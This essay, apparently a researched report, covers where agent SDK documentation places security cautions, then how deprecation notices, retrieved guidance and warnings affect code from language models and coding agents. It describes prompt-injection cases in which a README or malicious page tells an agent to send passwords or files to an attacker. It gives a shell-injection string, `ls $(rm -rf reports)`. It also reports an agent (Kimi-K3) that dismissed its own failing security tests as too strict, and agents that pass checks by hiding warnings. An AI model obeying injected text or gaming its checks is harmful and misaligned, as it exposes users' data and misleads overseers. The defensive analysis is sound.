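Anything a model reads can contain instructions. Anthropic gives the example of a project's README file with unusual instructions that the agent might act on. An attacker who can edit that file could use it to ask the agent to send the developer's passwords to another server, an attack called prompt injection.

Anthropic explains prompt injection on its secure-deployment page, alongside sandboxes, containers and network controls. The quickstart adds web search to the agent's tools without a caution. Anthropic reduces the risk without relying on the developer by giving the model a summary of the search results instead of the raw pages. The summary can presumably still include some of an attacker's text, so developers have reason to limit what the agent can do.

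OpenAI blocks the hosted container's network access by default. Its example code for enabling access allows connections to `pypi.org`, `files.pythonhosted.org` and `github.com`. A warning directly below the code advises developers to allow only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data, but anyone can open a GitHub account and upload files there. The example asks the agent to fetch web pages about software releases. A malicious page could contain instructions to send the container's files to the attacker's GitHub repository, and the network rules would allow the upload.

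OpenAI may have included GitHub because many projects publish releases there, and the container holds only the files the developer put in it. Still, the warning conflicts with the code it accompanies. Developers who skim for code will copy all three domains, and those who read the warning may assume OpenAI has already checked them.

Both companies also describe ways to keep passwords and access keys away from the model. The agent sends a request without the real key, and a separate service adds the key only if the request is going to an approved site. If an attacker manipulates the model, it has no key to reveal, but the files it can read remain at risk.

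In Microsoft's documentation, the advice on prompt injection appears just above the example for `DockerShellTool`, which runs commands in a container without network access. A developer can act on the advice by copying the next block of code. LangChain's advice to limit permissions, use read-only credentials and run software in containers appears in a general security policy.

| Documentation | Date | Caution about text from tools | What the example does |
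|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late 2026 | On the security page | Adds web search to an agent that edits files without approval |
| OpenAI | Late 2026 | Below the network example | Allows a site where an attacker could receive data |
| Microsoft | November 2026 | Above the container example | Runs commands in a container with no network |

Prompt injection suits a central page better than the other hazards do because it usually becomes harmful only when several ordinary settings are combined. An agent that only searches the web can't delete files, and one that only edits local files has less contact with strangers' text. The danger grows when one agent can do both and also send data out. A caution could still appear beside the snippet that adds the second ability. For example, Anthropic could add a comment beside `"WebSearch"` in the quickstart to warn that the agent will now read text from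 strangers while it has permission to change files.

### Warnings in names and required arguments

React, a library for building web pages, made many developers familiar with warnings placed in names. Suppose the bookshop uses React to display its customer reviews. By default, React shows HTML in a review as ordinary text, so an attacker's code appears but doesn't run. A developer who wants the browser to treat the review as HTML has to write `dangerouslySetInnerHTML={{__html: review}}`. Without it, the page stays safe, but a harmless review with bold text shows its formatting tags.

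LangChain uses a similar warning for tools that send web requests. Yurtsev's *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool* (2024) added an argument called `allow_dangerous_requests`, set to `False` by default, but noted that it wasn't clear whether an opt-in was necessary. The argument for an opt-in is that an agent able to request any address can also reach private ones. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-2828* (2025), an attacker could use an early version of LangChain's toolkit to reach services on the local network and information held by the cloud provider. The word "dangerous" doesn't explain this risk, and the short description in the code only refers developers to the documentation.

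| Protection | What happens if the developer leaves out the opt-in |
|---|---|
| React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` | The page shows the HTML as text |
| LangChain's `allow_dangerous_requests` | The tool can't make requests |
| Microsoft's `acknowledge_unsafe` | The developer can't turn off approval |

LangChain's refusal initially affected more software than intended. Its toolkits for OpenAPI, a format for describing web APIs, used the request tools internally but didn't pass on the new argument. Lee, in *community[minor]: add allow_dangerous_requests for OpenAPI toolkits*, proposed a repair and explained that the toolkits couldn't make requests without it. A toolkit's maintainer could also fix such a failure by permanently setting the argument to `True` inside the toolkit, but developers who used the toolkit would then never see the warning.

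A required argument also does little when an example already includes it. In *Python*, the pull request that added Microsoft's shell tool, alliscode (2026) described `acknowledge_unsafe=True` as an opt-in "with a self-documenting name". An example in Microsoft's *agent-framework-tools*, the page for an early alpha release, restricted the tool to commands beginning with `ls` or `cat`, plus `git status`, but also set `approval_mode="never_require"` and `acknowledge_unsafe=True`. Anyone who copied the example for the restriction also turned off approval and acknowledged a risk they might not have considered.

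The restriction was also weak because the pattern for `ls`, which lists files, checks only how a command begins. It therefore accepts `ls $(rm -rf reports)`. The shell runs the part in brackets first, deleting the folder before listing anything. With approval turned off, nobody would see the command before it ran. By November 2026, Microsoft had changed the example to require approval and added a warning above it that the filters can allow embedded commands.

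An automated review of the pull request had found similar problems in two other samples. One said the tool blocked destructive commands by default, which it no longer did, and the other treated a list of allowed commands as sufficient reason to turn off approval. Alliscode then removed the false claim about default blocking. Maintainers could regularly use such reviews to check their examples against their security advice, since developers may copy an example without reading the advice.

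Some dangerous settings have names that don't suggest danger. LangChain can rebuild saved prompt templates from a file, but templates in the Jinja2 format can contain code that runs on the developer's computer. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373*, an entry in a database of security faults, LangChain now blocks Jinja2 by default. Developers who need it pass `init_validator=None`. A warning to do this only with trusted data appears below the example, so it isn't included when they copy the code. A colleague who searches the project for "unsafe" or "dangerous" won't find the setting.

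A third-party Rust library for Claude, documented on Docs.rs, puts a warning in the name of the type that a program must use to skip permissions, `DangerousClient`. The type produces an error unless the developer has also set an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program, so copying the line of code is not enough. However, a tutorial can also include the command for setting the variable, and a developer in a hurry may copy both.

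There is little direct evidence that alarming names change what developers write, and the `hazmat` module in the 2017 comparison of encryption libraries was a poor test of this. Such names more clearly help reviewers, although a reviewer who sees `acknowledge_unsafe=True` in every project may stop noticing it.

### Refusing to compile unsafe code

A compiler can go further and reject unsafe code. In some of Google's web libraries, functions that insert HTML accept only special types such as `SafeHtml`, so a program that passes an ordinary string doesn't compile. Developers get a `SafeHtml` value from functions that clean or check the text. A React developer can type `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` and continue, but developers using these libraries have to change how they produce the HTML or ask for an exception.

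Google's success with compiler errors supports this approach, but the company uses them only for checks with no effective false positives. A check that blocks an unprotected shell wouldn't meet that standard, because some developers probably have good reasons to use one.

If an SDK gave protected and unprotected tools different types, a compiler could reject a program that connects an unsandboxed shell to an agent with web search, though it couldn't check commands the model hasn't written yet. In Python, which most agent SDKs support, a type checker could report the same mistake before the program runs. Teams that don't use a type checker would still need the SDK to check at run time.

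### Making the default safe

A safe default can protect developers who never read a warning. Suppose 1,000 developers copy a shell example, and 200 of them need commands to run outside a sandbox. If the example has no sandbox but includes a caution that 70% of the other 800 follow, 240 developers run the tool unprotected without needing to. If the example uses a sandbox, all 800 start out protected. The sandbox does worse only if more than 240 of them turn it off because it causes them trouble.

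That could happen if the sandbox often stops ordinary work. A container without network access can't install a missing package, so a simple request to run the tests may fail. Microsoft's container tool also needs Docker or similar software on the developer's computer. Anthropic describes a lighter sandbox that uses the operating system instead of a container to limit file and network access, though it provides weaker isolation than a separate virtual machine.

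Developers are also more likely to keep a sandbox if they can loosen it a little at a time. If the only choices are no network and full access to the computer, someone who needs to download one package will probably choose full access. Developers adding a Content Security Policy are similarly tempted to permit everything when the browser blocks a map.

Approval prompts are a weaker default than a sandbox because they protect only as long as someone keeps reading them. Microsoft's alpha page called approval the tool's "actual security boundary", but the November version explains that approval doesn't isolate the shell and that production systems need separate protection. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced built-in sandboxes for running agents' work. Developers still need approval prompts for actions such as refunds.

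### A shell tool page, rewritten

Suppose the documentation of an imaginary SDK introduces its shell tool with this example:

```python
from examplesdk import Agent, ShellTool

agent = Agent(tools=[ShellTool(approval="never")])
agent.run("Run the tests and fix any failures.")
```

The tool in the example runs commands on the developer's computer without a sandbox or approval. A sentence at the bottom of the page advises developers to read the security guide before deployment, but a developer can copy the example and see it work without reaching that sentence.

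The SDK's maintainers could change the default and rewrite the page as follows:

An agent SDK's documentation can put each caution beside the code or setting it applies to. Suppose a shell tool runs commands in a container that, by default, has no network access and can change only the folder the developer chooses. In the sample code, a comment directly above the line that creates the agent can warn that the agent can delete anything in `./project` and tell developers to commit their work first. The instructions for allowing Python package installs, which involve adding `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` to the tool's `domains` setting, can warn that files and web pages may contain instructions that trick the agent into sending data away. They can also tell developers not to add a site where strangers can receive uploads. For projects that need to run commands outside the container,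 the guide to running on the developer's own computer can explain the risks alongside the setting.

The setting in that guide would be `allow_access_to_whole_computer=True`. The name is longer than `unsafe=True`, but it shows a reviewer what the agent can reach. Commands outside the container would also need approval by default, and the guide's example would include code for answering approval requests. Without that code, developers would have the same reason to turn approval off as they do with Microsoft's opening example.

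If the agent tries to install a package before the developer has allowed network access, the SDK would print this message:

```text
WARNING: Shell tool blocked network access
agent.py, line 4: "pip install httpx" tried to reach pypi.org
To allow specific sites, see: Shell tool > Domains
```

The message identifies the blocked command, the site and the line where the developer set up the tool. It directs the developer to the narrow permission and doesn't mention the setting that removes the container. The agent would also receive the message as the command's output, and a model may not respond to it as a person would.

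Evidence from developers supports some parts of this design more than others.

| Choice | Evidence from developers | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Put the caution inside the example | Developers in the Google Maps study found advice sooner when it was near functional code | That they will commit their work after reading a comment |
| Include the protection in the code | Students with complete, secure examples wrote safer encryption code | That the benefit extends to agents |
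| Use a container by default | Python developers avoided several encryption mistakes with libraries that didn't leave them those choices | That developers will keep a container that sometimes blocks their work |
| Show a message when the tool blocks a command | Developers repaired 8 of 11 weak choices after PyCrypto's warning | That a block works as well as a warning about code that still runs |
| Keep the message short, with a location and a link | Developers in focus groups preferred this | That it leads to safer settings than a longer message |
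| Leave the broad opt-out out of the message | Some focus-group participants feared that people would copy such an instruction without thinking | That hiding it reduces careless use |
| Name the consequence in the argument | None | That a specific name works better than "unsafe" or "dangerous" |

The case for the container is strongest because it protects even developers who ignore the whole page. The case for the comment about committing work is weaker because a developer may read it, agree and still run the example without committing, especially if the agent has never deleted anything before. The SDK could instead save a copy of the folder at the start of each run, which would take more disk space but wouldn't depend on developers remembering to commit.

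No published experiment appears to have compared positions for cautions in an agent SDK's documentation. The SDK's maintainers could run one by randomly giving developers the old or new page, asking them to build the test-fixing agent, and counting how many finished programs gave the agent unrestricted access to the computer. If the true shares were 30% with the old page and 15% with the new one, they would need about 120 developers in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is more than twice as many as in the entire Google Maps study. To separate the effect of the default from that of the caution, they would also need a third group whose page had the container but no caution.

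## Whether notices change the code that models write

A developer can ask a language model to write a program with an SDK and never open the SDK's documentation. A warning then has to influence the model instead. How likely it is to do so depends on the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input when it produces its next output. If the context holds only the request, the model relies on what it learned in training. A developer or a search tool may also add documentation to the context. An agent also gets information by running the code it writes and receiving the output.

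urllib3's old `getheaders()` method can turn up in all three situations. Suppose a developer asks for a function that fetches a web page and returns the headers of the server's reply. Working from training alone, the model writes `response.getheaders()` or `response.headers`, depending on which was more common in similar code. If the context includes urllib3's changelog, the model also has the notice that recommends `headers`. An agent that runs the function may get a warning as well, depending on the installed version.

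### Old examples in the training data

A language model writes code by predicting what text is likely to come next, which it learns to do from existing code. Suppose its training data contains the same amount of urllib3 code from each of ten years. Everyone used `getheaders()` for the first eight years, then the maintainers deprecated it and half of new code used `headers` instead. The old call would still make up 90% of the examples.

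The model also learns what usually follows `response.` mainly from programs, while the notice is in a changelog. Training can connect the two, but the connection has to outweigh many examples in code. Python's own `http.client` module adds more of these examples because it has a current method with the same name as the deprecated one. Developers who leave deprecated calls in place, as most did in Java, also leave more old examples for later models to learn from.

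According to *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024), models recommend deprecated functions because their training data contains them and because the models get no information about deprecation when they write code. The study had models complete code that used eight Python libraries. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the study's overall rate of deprecated calls at 25–38%. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a rate of 37.4% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2022.

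The code around the gap strongly affected which call the models wrote. They wrote a deprecated call 70–90% of the time when the surrounding code came from a function that had originally used one, but only 9–18% of the time when the original function had used the replacement. A model asked to extend an old file will therefore tend to use deprecated calls too. This is sometimes correct, because the project may depend on an old version of the library that lacks the replacement.

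Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still have trouble with changes to libraries. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The tasks included filling in a missing call in real code and recalling a function's parameters. The paper compared results for functions that stayed the same across versions with results for functions that were changed, added or removed.

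| Model (June 2026 study) | Average score on unchanged functions | Average score on changing functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The gap was widest for the newest versions of each library. This fits the idea that older examples dominate the training data, although Cipollone and colleagues didn't count the examples. They tested the models without extended reasoning. When they turned it on for three models, scores rose, but the gap still widened with each new version.

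Adding the required version to the prompt, in a comment such as `# requires:torch==2.4`, did not improve the models' choice of function. Adding a description of what the function should do improved it by 10–20 points. A version number helps only a model that has already learned what changed in that version, whereas a description gives the model new information.

The models rarely chose functions missing from the requested version. They mostly used familiar ones that exist in nearly every version. This code usually runs, so an agent gets no error that would prompt it to consult the documentation.

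*LibEvoBench* doesn't report how often models used deprecated functions. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) allows an estimate because it scored programs twice, once accepting only current functions and once accepting deprecated ones too. When migrating code to another version, its best customised model, a mixture-of-experts variant, scored 50.0% under the strict rule and 80.5% under the lenient one. About 38% of the programs that passed the lenient test therefore relied on something deprecated. Neither study gives a rate for a leading 2026 model that can be compared with the 2024 figures.

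### A notice in the prompt

Ashik and colleagues tested what happens when the notice is in the model's context. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries, 45 of which were deprecations or removals with a recommended replacement. For example, one notice was that SciPy no longer had its own `histogram` function and programmers should use NumPy's. All 11 models were trained on data from before December 2023, which was unlikely to include the changes.

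The models used the replacement in an average of 59% of the deprecation cases when given only the notice, and 95% when also given the replacement's documentation. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was one of the two best models with the notice alone. It used the replacement in 40 of 45 cases, but only 25 of those programs ran. With the documentation, it used the replacement in all 45 cases, and 40 of the programs ran. The notice was usually enough for GPT-4o mini to choose the right function, but the model often needed the documentation to use that function correctly.

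In the urllib3 example, the notice would probably be enough, because replacing `getheaders()` with `headers` requires no other knowledge. But Ashik and colleagues' prompts asked for code that used the replacement. A developer who wants a page's headers doesn't ask for a particular method, and the notice might be one line in a long changelog. The 59% and 95% figures therefore measure how well these older models followed an instruction, and may overstate how often the same models would act on a notice they found during other work.

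The influence of old examples also explains only some of the failures. Across all types of change, 195 programs did not reflect the update even though the model had the documentation and instructions to check its own work. Of these, only 16.4% used the old function alone, while 42.1% left out the required change altogether.

### Security guidance for Java code

Ignoring a deprecation notice may do no harm for years. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested documentation for security code, where mistakes matter more. GPT-5.5 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were each given 12 tasks that used Java's security functions, such as encrypting data, deriving a key from a password and checking a server's certificate. Each task had three wordings, and each model wrote 30 programs per wording under each of 11 conditions, for a total of 23,760 programs.

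In most conditions, the researchers added five passages from a collection of 2,954. The collection included API documentation, official guides, 20 secure code examples and 13 descriptions of common mistakes. One search method, BM25, matched words in the task with words in the passages. Three others used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so they could find relevant passages with different wording.

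| Text added to the task | Llama-3.3-70B: programs with a security mistake | GPT-5.5: programs with a security mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| General instruction to write secure, modern code | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Passages found by matching words | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Passages found with embeddings (three methods) | 25.8–29.5% | 5.6–14.2% |
| Passages chosen by a researcher | 21.5% | 9.1% |
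| API documentation only | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Official guides only | 39.4% | 14.0% |
| Code examples only | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| Descriptions of common mistakes only | 29.5% | 0% |

The percentages cover programs that compiled and used the required functions. The general instruction and the word search made only a small difference for Llama, which could be due to the choice of tasks. The embedding searches cut Llama's rate of mistakes by about half. They also helped GPT-5.5, although the general instruction alone had already halved its rate of mistakes.

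API documentation was the least useful of the four sources for both models. Llama did best with code examples, as human developers often do. GPT-5.5 did best with explicit descriptions of mistakes, and made none of the known mistakes in 1,016 programs. But Lu and colleagues derived those descriptions from the same list they used to mark the programs, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would avoid other mistakes. With the descriptions, 94.1% of GPT-5.5's programs compiled and used the required functions, compared with 100% with code examples.

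Some mistakes remained even when a researcher had picked the passages for each task. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had the relevant information but failed to satisfy every requirement at once. To derive a key from a password, for example, a program must handle the password safely, choose an unpredictable salt (random data mixed with the password) and repeat the calculation enough times. If a model makes each of four such decisions correctly 97% of the time, about 11% of its programs will contain a mistake.

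The programs were first drafts that the models couldn't compile or revise, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off. One researcher did all the manual checking, so nobody measured whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

### General and specific reminders

A reminder to write secure code takes one sentence and needs no search system. BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications, tests the resulting programs with real attacks. It compares a general security reminder with one that names the weaknesses the attacks will target. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gives BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a general reminder on coding agents, using 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. They asked for code that was also "secure and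 free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Benchmark | Correct and secure with no reminder | With a general reminder | With the weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | BaxBench | 56.1% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Last Secure Code Benchmark | 24.7% | 46.2% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | Last Secure Code Benchmark | 21.3% | 38.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Last Secure Code Benchmark | 22.0% | 37.6% | Not tested |
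| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Last Secure Code Benchmark | 18.0% | 19.1% | Not tested |

For Claude Opus 4.5, naming the weaknesses produced a gain of 12.5 points, and the general reminder produced a gain of 10. The model could evidently avoid many of these faults but didn't always do so unprompted. Wu and colleagues' results from October 2026 are similar for three of their four models. The reminder hardly affected how often the programs worked, but most were still either insecure or faulty.

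The general reminder helped with faults that careful programmers avoid in almost any program. With it, GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max wrote correct and secure code in about half of the tasks that involved memory safety, file paths or turning stored data back into objects. They still did very badly on tasks that involved withholding private information or refusing requests to unsafe addresses. Requests to unsafe addresses are the risk behind LangChain's `allow_dangerous_requests` setting. To prevent them, a model has to know which addresses are private in a particular system, and a general reminder to be secure doesn't include that information.

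BaxBench calls its specific reminder unrealistic because a developer would have to anticipate every weakness. That objection is fair when the developer writes the prompt, but a library's maintainers often know how people misuse a function and can describe the misuse beside that function. A general reminder could then cover ordinary good practice, and the documentation could explain hazards that a model can't infer from the request.

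Farinha tried to make specific advice more practical with a tool that selects security requirements from a manual to suit each task, without information about the benchmark's attacks. On 28 BaxBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 26 working programs without the requirements, and 17 of them were secure. With the requirements, it wrote 21 working programs, and 18 were secure. The secure share of working programs rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of programs that were both working and secure rose by only one.

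Some of the lost programs were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, so it rejected the test password `pass1`, and another would not start with the 11-character secret key the benchmark supplied. A company might welcome both rules, so counting these programs as failures may understate the value of the advice. But if a developer's existing users had five-character passwords, the new program would lock them out. Farinha also wrote the manual and tested only a few dozen tasks, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

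### Warnings that an agent sees

An agent that writes `response.getheaders()` may find out about the deprecation when it runs the code, depending on the version of urllib3 and Python's settings.

| Version and settings | What the agent receives | Does the program finish? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6.1, with the call in an imported module | No message | Yes |
| 2.7.0 | A `FutureWarning` | Yes |
| 2.7.0, run with `-W error::FutureWarning` | An error containing the warning's text | No |
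| 3.0, if the maintainers remove the method as planned | An error that the object has no attribute `getheaders` | No |

No published experiment appears to have tested whether coding agents act on a warning when the program still runs, or what they do when the same warning becomes an error. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Agent software often treats warnings and errors differently. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a software layer that detects when an agent's tool call has failed. Its rules look for signs such as an error flag, an exception at the start of the output or a non-zero exit code, which is a number a program returns to report failure. Under these rules, the first two rows of the table would count as successes and the last two as failures. The model can still read the `FutureWarning`, but nothing besides its text marks it as a problem.

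Agents may also stop once the visible checks pass. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (May 2026), a study of how agents update tests after a program changes, examined one run in which Codex CLI used a Claude Sonnet model. The agent repaired every failing test, added a new one and stopped when all the tests passed and covered enough of the code. It had no reason to look for old tests that still passed but no longer matched the program. For the same reason, an agent can easily miss a deprecated call that still works.

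Wu and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which the agent, running Kimi-K3, had to write a Java service that imports files in YAML, a text format for data. It wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests. But it used a loading function that lets an uploaded file determine which Java objects the program creates, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safer loader and passed.

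Security experts then examined 20 failed attempts by each model. When Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes argued that the test was too strict and left the code unchanged, much as a developer might dismiss a warning as a false positive. But the experts examined only failures, so their review can't show how often the model responded correctly.

Other studies show that models readily follow warnings when addressing them is part of the task. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that receives one static-analysis warning at a time, decides whether it is a real problem, and repairs the code or suppresses the warning. It produced plausible fixes for 96.8% of the warnings, and 86.3% were correct in a manual check. This task is more like a Google engineer's week of fixing FindBugs warnings than ordinary programming, where developers weigh a warning against their other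 goals.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested giving models alerts while they wrote new code. In November 2026, this guidance raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Repeatedly repairing finished code raised it slightly more, to 66.2%, but used more than five times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process).

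The models in that study also tended to follow alerts that contradicted the task, which broke the program. For example, a task might require comparing a file's MD5 fingerprint with one published by its supplier. If an analyser flags MD5 as weak and the model switches to SHA-512, the alert disappears but the fingerprints will never match. Because these models sometimes followed irrelevant alerts, while developers often ignore even correct ones, false positives could do more damage with models than with developers, at least when the alerts arrive as instructions for writing the code. The study recommends filtering out alerts that conflict with the task.

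### Turning the warning into an error

Errors are easier for an agent to act on than warnings because the program can't finish until something changes. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) gave models access to a compiler and found that they could use clear messages to fix code, especially when the message identified the faulty line, but that ambiguous messages were less useful. The benefit also depends on having something to run. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Codex, OpenHands and Claude Code on tasks without an existing project or tests, and two of the three did no better than a comparable model writing the code directly.

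Running tests with `-W error::FutureWarning` would therefore probably make an agent deal with `getheaders()`. But the agent could make the tests pass by switching to `headers`, by adding a line that hides the warning, or by requiring an older version of urllib3. Students who got a compiler error about a misspelled method took a similar shortcut when they deleted the annotation that had revealed the misspelling.

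Researchers could give agents the same project under each row of the table, ask for an unrelated change, and count how many agents replaced the deprecated call, hid the warning or chose an older version. They should also count agents that left the call alone but mentioned it to the developer, since rewriting code outside the request can be unwelcome. The test would need many different deprecated calls, because repeated runs on one project would mostly show how agents handle that project.

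Turning the warning into an error before the method is removed also gives the agent better information, because the warning, unlike the error after removal, can name the replacement. The agent then sees that name just when it needs to change the line. This is enough for `headers`, but GPT-4o mini's 15 broken programs suggest that a warning about a more complicated replacement should include a working example or its location.

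## How a caution's position, repetition and source affect a model

A model can act on a caution only if the caution is in its context. The software around the model selects that context and often supplies fragments of a page rather than the page a human reader would see.

### How documentation reaches the context

A warning reaches a coding agent most directly through the project's own instruction file. McMillan (2026) explains in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the `CLAUDE.md` file in a project's main folder at the start of every session, and one in a subfolder when it works there. Many other agents read a similar file called `AGENTS.md`. The alternative is to let the agent look information up. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares agents that always receive the whole file with agents that receive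 only a hint about pages they can retrieve.

Library documentation usually comes through a search. The software converts each page to plain text, splits it into passages, compares the passages with the request and adds the closest matches to the context. Suppose a page about the imaginary SDK's shell tool becomes these two passages:

```text
Passage 1
The shell tool uses your account's permissions and can delete
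any of your files. Use it only inside a container.
```

Passage 2
Fixing tests. To have an agent run the tests and fix failures:
agent = Agent(tools=[ShellTool(approval="never")])
agent.run("Run the tests and fix any failures.")
```

Suppose a developer asks for an agent that runs the project's tests and fixes failures. The second passage, which has the code, matches almost every important word of the request, while the first, which has the caution, is about permissions and containers. If the search returns only the best match, the model gets the code without the caution. A person who opened the page would see the caution just above the example, roughly where the Google Maps study suggests putting it.

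The page's maintainers can reduce this risk by writing the caution as a comment inside the code, which keeps them together unless the software splits the code block itself. The search software could also attach the page's opening warning to every passage from that page.

Converting a page to plain text removes colours, borders and the strikethrough on deprecated names. A warning box that begins with the word "Warning" keeps its label, but the text of one marked only by an icon looks like ordinary text.

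Agents also shorten what they read. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) limited the output of each shell command to 2,000 tokens for Qwen Code, one of their four agents. That is roughly 1,500 English words, so an agent that opened a long page this way would miss part of it. They also had Qwen Code compress the conversation once it filled 60% of the available context. A summary might keep the name of the shell tool but lose the advice about the container, even though the model had received both earlier.

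Models use the middle of a long context less reliably than the rest. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) rejects some people's conclusion that software should therefore cut it, because information that is hard to use may still be needed, and cutting it makes it unavailable to the model.

### Position in a long context

The belief that models neglect the middle of their input comes largely from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents and asked a question that one of the documents answered. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last. Some newer models show this pattern clearly in one test but hardly at all in another.

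Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long text. When the text around it was 64,000 tokens of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash, an older model, was 88 percentage points less accurate with the problem in the middle than at the end. Three of four newer models showed almost no difference. But all four did worse with the problem in the middle when the surrounding problems had no answers, even in a context of 8,000 tokens.

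| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: change from end to middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 points | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 points | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 points | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 points | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |

A second copy at the end restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the models could evidently solve the problems. A second copy in the middle helped less. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a surrounding problem, so the models often seem to have solved the wrong problem.

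These percentages don't predict how often a model would overlook a caution, because a caution isn't a problem to solve. They do suggest that similar text nearby can matter as much as position. A model may have the same difficulty with a reference page that has warnings about twenty related functions, because it has to match each warning to its function.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether models' weakness in the middle of long inputs is permanent. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it mathematically from the transformer, the design behind most language models, and finds it before training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that further training on long texts reduced it in the model Hunyuan-A13B. These results are compatible if training can offset a tendency that the design creates. On the benchmark *MGAL* (2026), accuracy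 was still lowest in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence.

Order within a list of instructions has no consistent effect either. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no stable relationship between an instruction's position and whether models followed it in lists of ten. In the longer lists of *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early items more reliably, while Claude and Gemini did better with later ones. A library's maintainers don't know which model will read their page, so they can't choose an order to suit it. They also can't put a reminder at the end of the context, because only the agent's software controls what goes there.

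### Many instructions at once

A model may receive a long list of cautions along with a project's other rules. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must contain up to 500 given words. When there were 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them.

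That limit is out of date. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI, repeated the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words when the list reached around 750, while GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in a list of 5,000.

Including a required word is much simpler than following a caution. The instruction to include "customer" always applies, and the model can satisfy it anywhere in the report. A caution against allowing network access to sites where strangers can receive uploads applies only when the model writes network settings, and the model has to recognise which sites qualify. GPT-5.5's score shows that a model can handle a long list, but not that it would apply every caution in the list at the right moment.

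A model can usually follow each rule and still rarely follow all of them in the same answer. If it follows each of 80 independent rules 97% of the time, it follows all 80 in 0.97⁸⁰, or about 9%, of its answers. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test of five models in which almost no answer was free of violations once there were 80 rules.

In another study in Kutomanov's review, giving models a harder task at the same time reduced their compliance with rules about the form of an answer by 2–21%, but hardly affected compliance with prohibitions. This is mildly encouraging, since many cautions are prohibitions. A further study in the review found that over a 50-turn conversation, compliance fell by more than 11% with a single rule and by more than 38% with several rules at once.

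### Instruction files in real projects

McMillan tested position and length in the kind of file that coding agents load automatically. The file contained an instruction for Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, which Claude Code never wrote without the instruction. The experiment had 1,650 sessions, most with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Compliance varied only slightly, from 61.8% to 67.7%, across five positions of the instruction in a 250-line file, and from 60.0% to 67.7% across files of 25 to 500 lines. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a position effect of less than about six points. A contradictory instruction in a second file made no detectable difference. These results don't conflict with those of the mathematics test, because even a 500-line file is short compared with that test's 64,000-token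 contexts.

The task mattered more, with compliance at 71.3% when the agent built a new dashboard and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also changed during a session. In the dashboard task, functions in component files had the comment 98% of the time if they were among the first three the agent wrote, 66% from the fourth to the fifteenth, and 14% from the sixteenth to the twenty-third. Page and layout files kept a high rate throughout. McMillan noticed this pattern after collecting the data, so another experiment needs to confirm it. If it holds, a rule that an agent reads at the start may need repeating when the agent reaches the dangerous step.

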